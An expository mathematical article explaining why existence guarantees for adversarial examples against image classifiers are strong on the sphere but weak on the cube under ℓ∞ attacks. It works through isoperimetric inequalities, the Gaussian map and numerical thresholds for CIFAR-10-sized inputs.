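# Why adversarial-example guarantees under ℓ∞ attacks are stronger on the sphere than on the cube

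## What does a theorem that guarantees adversarial examples say?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture that the program labels differently from the original, often when a person can see no difference between the two. Two research groups demonstrated such examples in 2013. Many others then proposed defences, but attackers soon broke most of them. These failures raised the mathematical question of whether any classifier could be free of adversarial examples.

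Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that adversarial examples are inevitable on some spaces, provided the data are not too concentrated in a small part of the space. They studied the unit sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin, and the unit cube, the set of all points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. For each, they derived an existence guarantee, a theorem that every classifier on the space has adversarial examples near a stated share of points.

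In a short remark after the cube theorem, Shafahi and colleagues note that when the attacker may change each coordinate by a small fixed amount (an ℓ∞ attack), the guarantee is "much stronger on the sphere" than on the cube. They ask whether the weakness on the cube is fundamental or "a failure of our approach", and answer that some sets in the cube grow nearly as slowly as their bound allows, so the theorems are "actually quite tight". The gap could still come from the geometry of the two spaces, from a loss somewhere in the proof, or from a distance of 0.1 meaning something different on a sphere of radius 1 than in a cube of side 1.

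### Images as points, classifiers as partitions

A picture is a list of brightness values, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per value. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32×32 pixels. Each image takes up 3,072 bytes, one for each of three colours at each pixel, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. A byte ranges from 0 to 255, so dividing by 255 turns every image into a point of the cube [0,1]^n with n = 3,072.

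Nearly all points of that cube look like coloured static, and the classifier in the theorem has to label those too. It divides the whole space into regions, one per class, which may have any shape and consist of any number of pieces. Separately, each class c has a probability density that describes where its images fall. When an image of class c falls outside the region labelled c, the classifier makes an ordinary mistake.

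### Three distances

If a picture of three grey pixels changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), its values change by 0.1, 0 and −0.2. The ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is the straight-line distance, √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.2. So an ℓ∞ attack of size ε may change every coordinate by up to ε at once, whereas an ℓ2 attack of size ε must keep the sum of the squared changes to at most ε².

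On the sphere, one can also use the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path along the surface between two points. On a sphere of radius 1, it equals the angle between the points in radians. The geodesic distance from the pole to the equator is π/2 ≈ 1.57, while the straight-line distance is √2 ≈ 1.41.

For CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, so each colour value may change by up to eight steps on its 255-step scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the set of images within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the original as a stand-in for images that look the same, and added that better notions of perceptual similarity would be worth having. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and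 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It took these values from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should survive any change of that size. The convention has held, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances diverge as the dimension grows. If all 3,072 coordinates move by 8/255, the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255 and the ℓ2 distance is 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. The cube's diagonal is √3,072 ≈ 55.4.

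### The quantities in the theorem

For a given classifier, the class fraction f_c is the share of the whole space that the classifier labels c. It doesn't depend on how common the class is among real images. Both theorems require f_c ≤ 1/2. This condition is mild because the fractions add up to 1, so at most one class can exceed 1/2.

The density factor is the highest density that the data of class c reach anywhere, relative to the uniform distribution. Shafahi and colleagues write it U_c on the cube and V_c on the sphere. A class whose data spread evenly over the entire space has a density factor of 1, the lowest possible value. If the data spread evenly over a tenth of the space, the factor is 10. In high dimensions it can become extremely large. Suppose the images of a class are uniform over the part of the CIFAR-10 cube where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1/2. Each coordinate still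 covers half its range, but the class fills only 2^−3072 of the cube, so its density factor is 2^3072, a number with 925 digits.

The ε-expansion of a set A is A together with all points within distance ε of it:

A(ε) = {x : d(x, y) ≤ ε for some y in A}.

The result depends on the distance d. In the plane, expanding a square under ℓ∞ gives a larger square, while ℓ2 gives the same shape with rounded corners, which covers less area.

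A point x of class c has an adversarial example within ε if the classifier assigns a label other than c to some point at distance at most ε from x. The safe set of class c contains the points that the classifier labels c and that have no adversarial example within ε.

### The argument that both theorems share

Let R be the region that the classifier labels c, and let R′ be the rest of the space.

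1. Since f_c ≤ 1/2, R′ fills at least half of the space.
2. Expand R′ by ε. A point of class c inside R′ already has the wrong label. A point of R inside the expansion lies within ε of a point with another label, so it has an adversarial example. The part of the space that the expansion leaves uncovered is exactly the safe set.
3. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a set of given volume must grow when it expands. Suppose it shows that the expansion of R′ fills at least 1 − δ of the space. Then the safe set fills at most δ.
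4. The density of class c nowhere exceeds U_c, so at most U_c × δ of the class's data can lie in the safe set.

It follows that a random data point of class c either has the wrong label or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − U_c × δ,

and the same holds on the sphere with V_c in place of U_c.

The proofs rely on isoperimetric inequalities. The classical one states that, of all closed surfaces around a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. The versions used here bound how much a set grows when it is expanded, and they hold for sets of any shape, so the theorem covers every classifier, including ones with fractal boundaries or millions of separate regions. The geometry enters the theorem only through δ. On the sphere, δ shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, but under ℓ∞ attacks on the cube, the proof yields a δ that does not shrink with dimension.

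### The argument in one dimension

Let the space be the interval [0,1], let the classifier label everything below 1/2 as class c, and take ε = 0.1. The class fraction is 1/2. The rest of the space is [1/2, 1], and its expansion is [0.4, 1]. The points from 0 up to 0.4 are not covered, so they are safe, and they form an interval of length 0.4.

No other classifier with the same class fraction has a larger safe set. If class c instead has two stripes, from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.5 to 0.75, the expansion removes length at three edges rather than one, and only 0.2 of the interval stays safe. Any region smaller than the whole interval has at least one edge, and each edge reduces the safe length by ε, or by whatever is left of its piece if that is less than ε. The single cut is therefore optimal, and δ = 1/2 − ε = 0.4. This is the isoperimetric inequality for the interval, at volume 1/2.

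To account for the density factor, the table varies where the data of class c fall while keeping the single cut at 1/2. A point is "attackable" if it is correctly labelled but has an adversarial example within distance 0.1.

| Data of class c, uniform on | Density factor | Guaranteed share, 1 − 0.4 × U_c | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% (50% mislabelled, 10% attackable) |
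| 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 20% (all attackable) |
| 0 to 0.1 | 10 | none (the formula gives −3) | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10 | none (the formula gives −3) | 100% (all attackable) |

Most of the 60% in the top row is error that occurs without any attack, because a classifier that assigns class c to half of the space must mislabel half of a class that is spread evenly over all of it. In general, the classifier can label class c perfectly only if U_c × f_c is at least 1, so when f_c ≤ 1/2, the density factor U_c must be at least 2.

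Once U_c × δ reaches 1 for a class, the theorem gives no information about whether points in that class are attackable. The bottom two rows have the same density factor and the same empty guarantee, but no point is attackable in one row and every point is attackable in the other.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give an example on the sphere where the theorem guarantees nothing and a robust classifier exists. All data of one class lie within geodesic distance 0.1 of a fixed point P, and their density grows without limit towards P. The data of the other class are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The sphere theorem yields nothing for the concentrated class because its density factor is infinite, but a flat cut at distance 0.1 from P is a robust classifier. Within the concentrated class, distance from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and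 0.1, so an attack of size 0.01 can move only a tenth of the points across the cut.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem shows that a nearby point with another label exists, but it gives no method for finding one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the search may be computationally infeasible. Shafahi and colleagues themselves list this as one way a classifier might be secure in practice despite the theorem.

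A real system's vulnerability also does not show that the theorem explains it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) separated four possible reasons why all known classifiers could be fooled: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. An existence guarantee bears only on the first. Bubeck and colleagues doubted that explanation for natural images, since people classify them fairly robustly. They also constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm of a broad type can learn one.

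The theorem is also limited because it covers every classifier, including the most robust one possible, and a trained network can be far more fragile than it guarantees. Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they enlarged images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the unavoidable vulnerability unchanged if the ℓ2 budget grows in step with the image. But ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training. Claims about particular kinds of network need their own proofs, such as the one for convolutional networks with random weights in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

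A point can count as attackable even when the classifier makes no errors. In the interval example, suppose the true boundary between the classes is at 1/2, so the classifier is perfect. The point 0.45 still counts as attackable because 0.52 is within 0.1 of it and has a different label. But 0.52 does belong to the other class, so the classifier labels it correctly.

Diochnos and colleagues sort definitions of adversarial examples by what they compare the classifier's label for the altered point with: its label for the original point, the true class of the original point, or the true class of the altered point. Shafahi and colleagues use the true class of the original point. (In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues describe Shafahi and colleagues' theorem as using the classifier's label for the original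 point, but the two comparisons are equivalent only where that label was correct.) A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples if the comparison is with the true class of the altered point, or under the definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), which also requires the true label to stay the same.

The choice of definition can change the numbers a lot. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits. Suppose the true rule is "these 5 bits are all 1", but a classifier checks whether 100 bits are all 1 instead. By their formulas, an attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, but at most 6 on average to reach an input that it gets wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier of photographs when the attacker's budget is small,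 because such small changes almost never alter what the picture shows.

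## How does the guarantee on the sphere work, and why does it cover ℓ∞ attacks?

Shafahi and colleagues need a value for δ to turn the shared argument into a theorem about the sphere. Here δ is the largest share of the sphere that can stay uncovered when a set filling at least half the sphere expands by ε. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this quantity, as a function of ε, the concentration function of a space. An inequality due to Paul Lévy identifies the set that grows least, and a short calculation shows how much it grows.

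### Lévy's inequality

By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, no set that covers at least half of the sphere has a smaller geodesic ε-expansion than a half-sphere. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) gives a more general version, in which a spherical cap expands least among all sets of a given area. A spherical cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, and a half-sphere is the cap whose cut passes through the centre.

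The half-sphere therefore plays the same role for the sphere as the single cut at 1/2 did for the interval. A bound for the half-sphere holds however a classifier divides the sphere.

The half-sphere where the first coordinate, x₁, is at most 0 has the equator x₁ = 0 as its edge. Expanding this half-sphere by a geodesic distance ε adds a band on the other side of the equator, giving all points with x₁ ≤ sin ε. So δ is the share of the sphere where x₁ exceeds sin ε.

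### Why most of the sphere lies near any equator

The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1. The sphere looks the same in every direction, so each square averages 1/n over the whole sphere. Since the first coordinate, x₁, averages 0, its standard deviation is 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, but only 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

Klartag also shows that √n · x₁ is almost exactly normally distributed when n is large, so in 3,072 dimensions about 95% of the sphere lies within 0.036 of the equator x₁ = 0. The same holds for every other equator. Most of the area can lie near each of them because a typical point has 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to only 1, so nearly all of its coordinates are small.

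In high dimensions, the sphere's area is concentrated near the equator because the slices parallel to it shrink quickly with distance from it. The slice at angle θ from the equator is a sphere of radius cos θ and dimension n − 2, so its size is proportional to cos θ raised to the power n − 2. At θ = 0.1 radians, where cos θ is about 0.995, the slice is 99.5% as large as the equator in three dimensions but only about one five-millionth as large in 3,072 dimensions.

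Lévy's inequality extends the result about equators to other boundaries. If a set covers between a tenth and nine tenths of the sphere, most of the sphere lies within a distance of order 1/√n from the set's boundary, however irregular that boundary is. The lecture notes *Math 710* (Barvinok, 2005) state the same fact in terms of functions. If a function's values at any two points on the sphere differ by no more than the distance between the points, its value at a typical point is within about 1/√n of its median.

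### How much a half-sphere grows

Shafahi and colleagues use the following lower bound for the share of the sphere that a half-sphere covers after expanding by ε:

1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

A slightly stronger bound has a short proof, which *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024) gives in a more general form. The uncovered part is a cap around the pole with geodesic radius r = π/2 − ε. Let v(r) be the cap's share of the sphere.

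1. Measure the angle θ from the pole. The slice at angle θ has radius sin θ, so v(r) is proportional to the integral of sin^(n−2) θ from 0 to r.
2. By the chain rule, sin^(n−1) r equals n − 1 times the integral of sin^(n−2) θ × cos θ over the same range.
3. The ratio of sin^(n−1) r to v(r) is therefore a constant times the average of cos θ over the cap. This average falls as the cap grows, because cos θ is smaller further from the pole.
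4. So v(r) / sin^(n−1) r is largest at r = π/2, where the cap is a half-sphere and the ratio equals 1/2. For every smaller cap, v(r) ≤ ½ sin^(n−1) r = ½ cos^(n−1) ε.
5. Since cos ε ≤ exp(−ε²/2), the uncovered share is at most ½ exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The constant √(π/8) is about 0.627, so the bound with ½ implies the one that Shafahi and colleagues use. They credit theirs to a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman, but the book's bound, as Aubrun and colleagues quote it, would have n − 2 in the exponent here instead of n − 1. Barvinok also has n − 2. The bound with n − 1 still holds, because the proof above establishes it. Aubrun and colleagues prove a stronger bound, with n in the exponent and ½ in front, for every n above 2.

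The table compares the bound with the true growth of a half-sphere for ε = 0.1. The figures come from the formulas above and the exact distribution of one coordinate.

| Dimension n | Standard deviation of a coordinate | Share actually covered | Share guaranteed by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 55% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 62% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.036 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.018 | all but 1.5 in 100 million | all but 13 in 100 million |

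In three dimensions the formula is useless because it guarantees that the expanded set covers less than half the sphere, and the set already covered half before it expanded. In 3,072 dimensions the formula gives an uncovered share about nine times too large, but that share is so small that the difference hardly matters.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Shafahi and colleagues concerns any classifier on the sphere and any class c with f_c ≤ 1/2. A random data point of class c is either mislabelled or has an adversarial example within geodesic distance ε, with probability at least

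1 − V_c × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The sphere's guarantee is the general guarantee 1 − V_c × δ with the sphere's δ filled in. By Lévy's inequality, the set of points with labels other than c expands at least as much as a half-sphere does. The half-sphere bound then implies that the safe set makes up at most √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.

### From geodesic distance to ℓ∞

Everything so far concerns the geodesic distance, but most attacks on image classifiers use ℓ2 or ℓ∞. For any two points x and y on the sphere,

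ℓ∞ distance ≤ ℓ2 distance ≤ geodesic distance.

The left-hand inequality holds because the square of the largest coordinate change is one of the terms in the sum of squares. The right-hand inequality holds because a straight line is shorter than an arc between the same two points. An adversarial example within geodesic distance ε is therefore also within ε in Euclidean and ℓ∞ distance, so the guarantee also applies to ℓ∞ attacks, with the same formula and ε.

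One of the two inequalities can be much looser than the other. According to Klartag, the geodesic distance is at most π/2 times the straight-line distance, and for short distances the two are nearly equal. The ℓ2 distance, however, can be up to √n times the ℓ∞ distance, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues therefore describe their theorem as fairly conservative, and add that "different values of ε will be appropriate depending on the norm".

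How conservative the guarantee is under ℓ∞ attacks depends on the classifier. Suppose a classifier on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions uses only the sign of x₁, and the class it assigns to positive x₁ has data spread evenly over the whole sphere. To flip that label, an attacker must reduce x₁ to 0. Keeping the point on the sphere then takes only tiny changes to the other coordinates, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is x₁. At an ε of about 0.042, 1% of the class is safe. The theorem needs an ε of 0.052 to guarantee the same result, so it is only slightly conservative for this classifier.

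A classifier that uses the sign of the sum of all coordinates gives the same half-sphere, rotated, so the geodesic distances don't change. But the attacker can now spread the change over all 3,072 coordinates, and an ℓ∞ attack of about 0.0008 is enough to leave only 1% safe. The theorem's 0.052 is about 65 times larger than necessary for this classifier. The theorem can't lower its bound to 0.0008 for every classifier, because the bound must also hold for the one that uses only x₁.

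### The thresholds in numbers

With V_c = 1, the guarantee reaches 99% when ε is about 2.88/√(n − 1). The table shows this threshold and the one for V_c = 2 at three image sizes. The largest dimension, 150,528, is that of a 224×224-pixel colour image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers.

| Dimension n | ε for 99%, V_c = 1 | ε for 99%, V_c = 2 | Largest V_c with a 99% guarantee at ε = 0.1 |
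|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.103 | 0.111 | none |
| 3,072 | 0.052 | 0.056 | about 74,000 |
| 150,528 | 0.0074 | 0.0080 | about 10^325 |

As in the interval example, much of what the guarantee covers at V_c = 1 is ordinary error. The case V_c = 2, where two classes each fill a half-sphere, is more natural and raises the thresholds by only about 8%.

These values of ε are small compared with the sphere's radius, but 0.052 is nearly three times the typical size of a coordinate in 3,072 dimensions.

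The threshold grows slowly with density, as the square root of the logarithm of V_c. In 3,072 dimensions, raising V_c from 1 to a million roughly doubles the threshold, from 0.052 to 0.108. At a fixed ε, the largest V_c for which the guarantee holds grows exponentially with the dimension. Each added dimension multiplies it by exp(ε²/2), which is about 1.005 for ε = 0.1.

If the density factor grows faster than this, the guarantee eventually fails, and image data can easily have such a factor. Brightness values are never negative, so images scaled to length 1 without first subtracting an average all lie in the part of the sphere where no coordinate is negative. That part makes up 2^−n of the sphere, so V_c is at least 2^n. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless ε exceeds about 1.18, which is three quarters of the way from the pole to the equator. Shafahi and colleagues present the sphere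 as a simple case for the proof and point out that real images do not lie on one.

### Two concentric spheres

Theorem 1 starts from a region that covers half of the sphere. Earlier, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used spherical isoperimetry to study much smaller regions, where accurate networks make their rare mistakes. The networks had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, mostly in 500 dimensions. A perfect classifier exists because the distance from the centre determines the class. Gilmer and colleagues searched for adversarial examples only on the sphere where the original point lay, so the true class never changed and every adversarial example they found was a real mistake.

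They proved a bound that links the error rate on the inner sphere to the average ℓ2 distance between a random point and the nearest error. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, with μ at most 1/2 but not zero, that average distance is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For a fixed error rate, the distance shrinks like 1/√n. Since ℓ∞ distances are never larger than ℓ2 distances, the bound holds for ℓ∞ as well.

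The proof again uses caps because, of all error sets with a given area, a cap has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, one coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a cap with 1% of the area starts only 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 above the equator. Most points lie close to the equator and are therefore about 0.10 away from the cap. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises this distance only to about 0.23. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* later used the same cap as the benchmark for a 2019 method of making accurate classifiers robust.

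Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points from the task, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a gradient-based search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors in fully trained networks, though this does not prove that none exist.

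To test whether the architecture was the cause, they trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. The largest design had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the bound allows. On this task, then, these networks could have been much more robust only if they had made fewer errors.

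One of the designs has an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients as its decision boundary, and it makes no mistakes if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Trained on 50 million points, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. Trained on one million, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were outside that range (325 of the 500 according to the text, 394 according to a figure caption). The deviations cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along an axis where the coefficient is wrong.

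Gilmer and colleagues doubted that error rate and distance to the nearest error would be as tightly linked for real images. For MNIST, they constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the data but was, on average, an ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. MNIST images, unlike points on a sphere, vary far more in some directions than in others, so a set of errors at the far end of a high-variance direction can be far from most images. A network could therefore become much more robust on MNIST without making fewer errors, unlike on the spheres.

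## Why does the guarantee on the cube become weak under ℓ∞ attacks?

The sphere proof works because one shape, the half-sphere, expands least at every attack size. No single shape does this on the cube, so Shafahi and colleagues move the problem to a different space where one does, then transfer the result back to the cube. The resulting guarantee is strong for ℓ2 attacks but almost nonexistent for ℓ∞ attacks of the usual size.

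### No single shape expands least

In the unit square, the sides don't count as part of a set's boundary, because the set can't expand past them, so placing a set in a corner can shorten its boundary. Among sets of a given area, the one with the shortest boundary is a quarter-disc around a corner for areas up to 1/π ≈ 0.32, and a strip along one side for areas from there up to one half.

Deng, Li and Liu (2026) proved in *Relative Isoperimetry in the Three-Dimensional Cube* which shapes have the least boundary area inside the cube for a given volume. The best shape is an eighth of a ball around a corner for volumes up to 4π/81 ≈ 0.155, a quarter-cylinder along an edge from there to 1/π, and a flat slab from 1/π to one half. Above one half, the best shapes are the complements of these. Geometers had long conjectured this answer, and Deng and colleagues report that OpenAI published a proof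 of an equivalent result shortly after the first version of their proof.

*Isoperimetric Inequalities on Slabs with applications to Cubes and Gaussian Slabs* (Emanuel Milman, 2024) showed that in 10 or more dimensions, the best set does not always consist of the points within some distance of a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional face. Yu (2026), in *Dimension-Free Isoperimetry Near Gaussian Contact Points*, proved that slabs are the only best sets in every dimension when the volume is within 0.0144 of one half. For very small volumes, Yu describes a better set in high dimensions, whose boundary depends on a sum of cosines, one for each coordinate. Nobody knows the best shape at every volume, but Yu conjectures that, in the limit of high dimension, the least boundary area follows seven different formulas as the volume rises from 0 to one half.

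Knowing the best shape at volume one half would not be enough to prove the theorem, because a set that starts at half the cube grows in volume as it expands, and the best shape changes with volume.

Which set of a given area grows least also depends on the size of the expansion, ε. In the unit square, a quarter-disc of radius 0.564 in a corner and a strip of width 0.25 both have area 0.25. An ℓ2 expansion by 0.05 adds 0.046 to the quarter-disc and 0.050 to the strip, while an expansion by 0.3 adds 0.337 to the quarter-disc and 0.300 to the strip. The strip grows less once ε exceeds about 0.145. Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev (2023) warn in *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε* that an enlarged set need not resemble the set of its new volume that grows least, so a proof that adds up the least growth at each stage can underestimate the total.

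### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem by using an inequality to bound the expansion from below without having to identify the set that expands least. They start in Gaussian space, where a random point has n independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution. The "volume" of a set in this space is the probability that a random point falls in it.

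By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, half-spaces grow least under ℓ2 expansion among sets of equal Gaussian volume. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, such as all points with z₁ ≤ a. Its volume is Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a. Expanding it by t moves the cut to a + t and increases the volume to Φ(a + t), so any other set of volume Φ(a) grows to at least Φ(a + t).

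Borell, and independently Sudakov and Tsirelson, proved this in the early 1970s, according to *On some inequalities for Gaussian measures*. Bobkov's *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube* (1997) gave an elementary proof that derives the result from an inequality about lists of zeros and ones.

Φ(a + t) does not depend on the dimension n, because a half-space such as z₁ ≤ a constrains only one coordinate. Adding more coordinates changes neither its volume nor its growth.

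### The map from Gaussian space to the cube

The link to the cube is a map that applies Φ to each coordinate separately:

T(z₁, …, z_n) = (Φ(z₁), …, Φ(z_n)).

If z₁ is standard normal, then Φ(z₁) is uniform between 0 and 1, because the probability that Φ(z₁) is at most u is u. The coordinates stay independent, so T turns a random Gaussian point into a uniformly random point of the cube. The volume of a set in the cube therefore equals the probability that T sends a random Gaussian point into that set.

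The map T also brings points closer together, because the slope of Φ is the normal density, which is never above 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. T therefore divides every coordinate difference by at least √(2π) ≈ 2.51. The factor is close to 2.51 in the middle of the cube, where a step from z₁ = 0 to 0.1 becomes a step from 0.5 to 0.540. It is much larger near a face, where a step from 2 to 2.1 becomes a step from 0.977 to 0.982, which is about 20 times shorter.

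This uneven shrinking loses some precision, but not much for ℓ2. Glaudo (2023), in *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube*, used the same map to bound the boundary area of sets in the cube. He proved that the bound is exact at volume one half, but that at every other volume between 0 and 1 it stays below the true minimum, however high the dimension. On the sphere, Glaudo notes, the least boundary areas, suitably rescaled, converge to the Gaussian ones as the dimension grows.

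### The proof step by step

The ℓp distance between two points is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinate changes. It is the sum of those changes when p = 1 and the ℓ2 distance when p = 2, and it approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows. The same proof covers all of these distances.

1. Let A be a set in the cube, and let α be the number for which Φ(α) is its volume. Let B be the set of Gaussian points that T sends into A. It also has volume Φ(α).
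2. Expand B by an ℓ2 distance t. By the Gaussian inequality, the expanded set has volume at least Φ(α + t).
3. Apply T. Each point of the expansion was within t of B, so its image is within an ℓ2 distance t/√(2π) of A.
4. Convert from ℓ2 to ℓp. The ℓp length of any change is at most n^(1/p\* − 1/2) times its ℓ2 length, where p\* = min(p, 2).
5. Choose t so that the distance after the conversion is exactly ε. This gives t = √(2πn)·ε/n^(1/p\*).

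The result is a lower bound for the expansion of any set in the cube:

vol A(ε) ≥ Φ(α + √(2πn)·ε/n^(1/p\*)).

For p = 1, the factor in step 4 is √n, because a change spread evenly over all coordinates has an ℓ1 length √n times its ℓ2 length. For every p from 2 upwards, including ∞, the factor is 1, because a change to a single coordinate has the same length in all of these norms. In these cases n cancels, and the term added to α is √(2π)·ε.

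### Theorem 2

To get a theorem about classifiers, apply this bound to R′, the part of the cube with labels other than c. If f_c ≤ 1/2, then R′ fills at least half of the cube and α is at least 0. The rest is the shared argument from the first section. A random data point of class c is either mislabelled or has an adversarial example within ℓp distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U_c × [1 − Φ(√(2πn)·ε/n^(1/p\*))].

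This is the full form of the bound for a class that fills half of the cube. For a smaller class, α is larger and the guarantee improves.

Theorem 2 of Shafahi and colleagues uses a simplified form, which replaces the normal tail 1 − Φ(x) with the larger quantity exp(−x²/2)/(√(2π)·x). For p ≥ 2 it becomes

1 − U_c × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in place of π in the exponent because the tail estimate in its appendix omits the ½ in x²/2. Shafahi and colleagues' summary page for the paper gives π, but omits the ε from the denominator. The error makes the published bound too strong. If the half of a 3,072-dimensional cube where the coordinates add up to at most n/2 is expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, about 10 in 100 million points stay uncovered, but the published formula allows at most 7.7 in 100 million. At small ε the two exponents give almost the same values.

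### One formula, three diameters

The table compares the bound in three norms. The last two columns use the full form with U_c = 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Diameter of the cube | Largest uncovered share δ, full form | δ, simplified form | ε for a 99% guarantee | That ε as a share of the diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | n | 1 − Φ(√(2π/n)·ε) | √n·exp(−πε²/n)/(2πε) | 51.4 | 1.7% |
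| ℓ2 | √n | 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) | exp(−πε²)/(2πε) | 0.93 | 1.7% |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) | exp(−πε²)/(2πε) | 0.93 | 93% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows contain the same formulas and the same threshold, 0.93, but an attack of that size can change a picture far more in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.93 moves a picture by less than a fiftieth of the cube's diagonal. An ℓ∞ attack of that size can change every pixel at once by enough to turn black almost white. Even an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

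Ismailov and colleagues used the Gaussian map to show that two sets that each fill 1% of the cube are never more than about 1.86 apart in ℓ2, whatever the dimension. This bound is strong, because two random points in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 22.6 apart. The researchers also describe pairs of sets of this size that are about 1.34 apart in high dimensions, so no proof could lower the bound by much. A bound of 1.86 is useless for ℓ∞, because no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞.

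The ℓ2 attack size can also grow to make up for a concentrated class. The class from the first section whose images fill the part of the cube where every coordinate is below 1/2 has a density factor of 2^3072. Under ℓ2, Theorem 2 starts to guarantee something for this class at ε ≈ 26. An attack of that size is very large, nearly half the cube's diagonal, but possible. Under ℓ∞, ε can't usefully exceed 1, and at ε = 1 the full form still allows an uncovered share of 0.6%. For a class that fills half of the cube, the guarantee is therefore empty at every ε up to 1 once the density factor exceeds about 164.

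Shafahi and colleagues consider Theorem 2 fairly tight for p = 1 and p = 2. The theorem becomes very loose for attacks that change only a few pixels, and they prove a separate theorem for those attacks.

### The guarantee at 8/255

The next table gives the ℓ∞ guarantee for a class that fills half of the cube, calculated from the two forms above. The figures are the same in every dimension.

| ε | Simplified form, U_c = 1 | Full form, U_c = 1 | Density factor at which the full form becomes empty |
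|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | −4.06 | 53.1% | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | 59.9% | 2.49 |
| 0.15 | 1.1% | 64.7% | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 89.5% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 164 |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the simplified form gives a "probability" of about −4, so it guarantees nothing. Even in the most favourable case, U_c = 1, it becomes positive only above ε ≈ 0.149, or 0.141 with the published exponent. This happens because the tail estimate has ε in its denominator and grows without limit as ε approaches 0, whereas the true normal tail never exceeds 1/2 there.

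The full form avoids this problem, but most of the 53.1% it guarantees is ordinary error, as in the interval example. At U_c = 2, the lowest value that allows a classifier without such errors, it guarantees only 6.3%.

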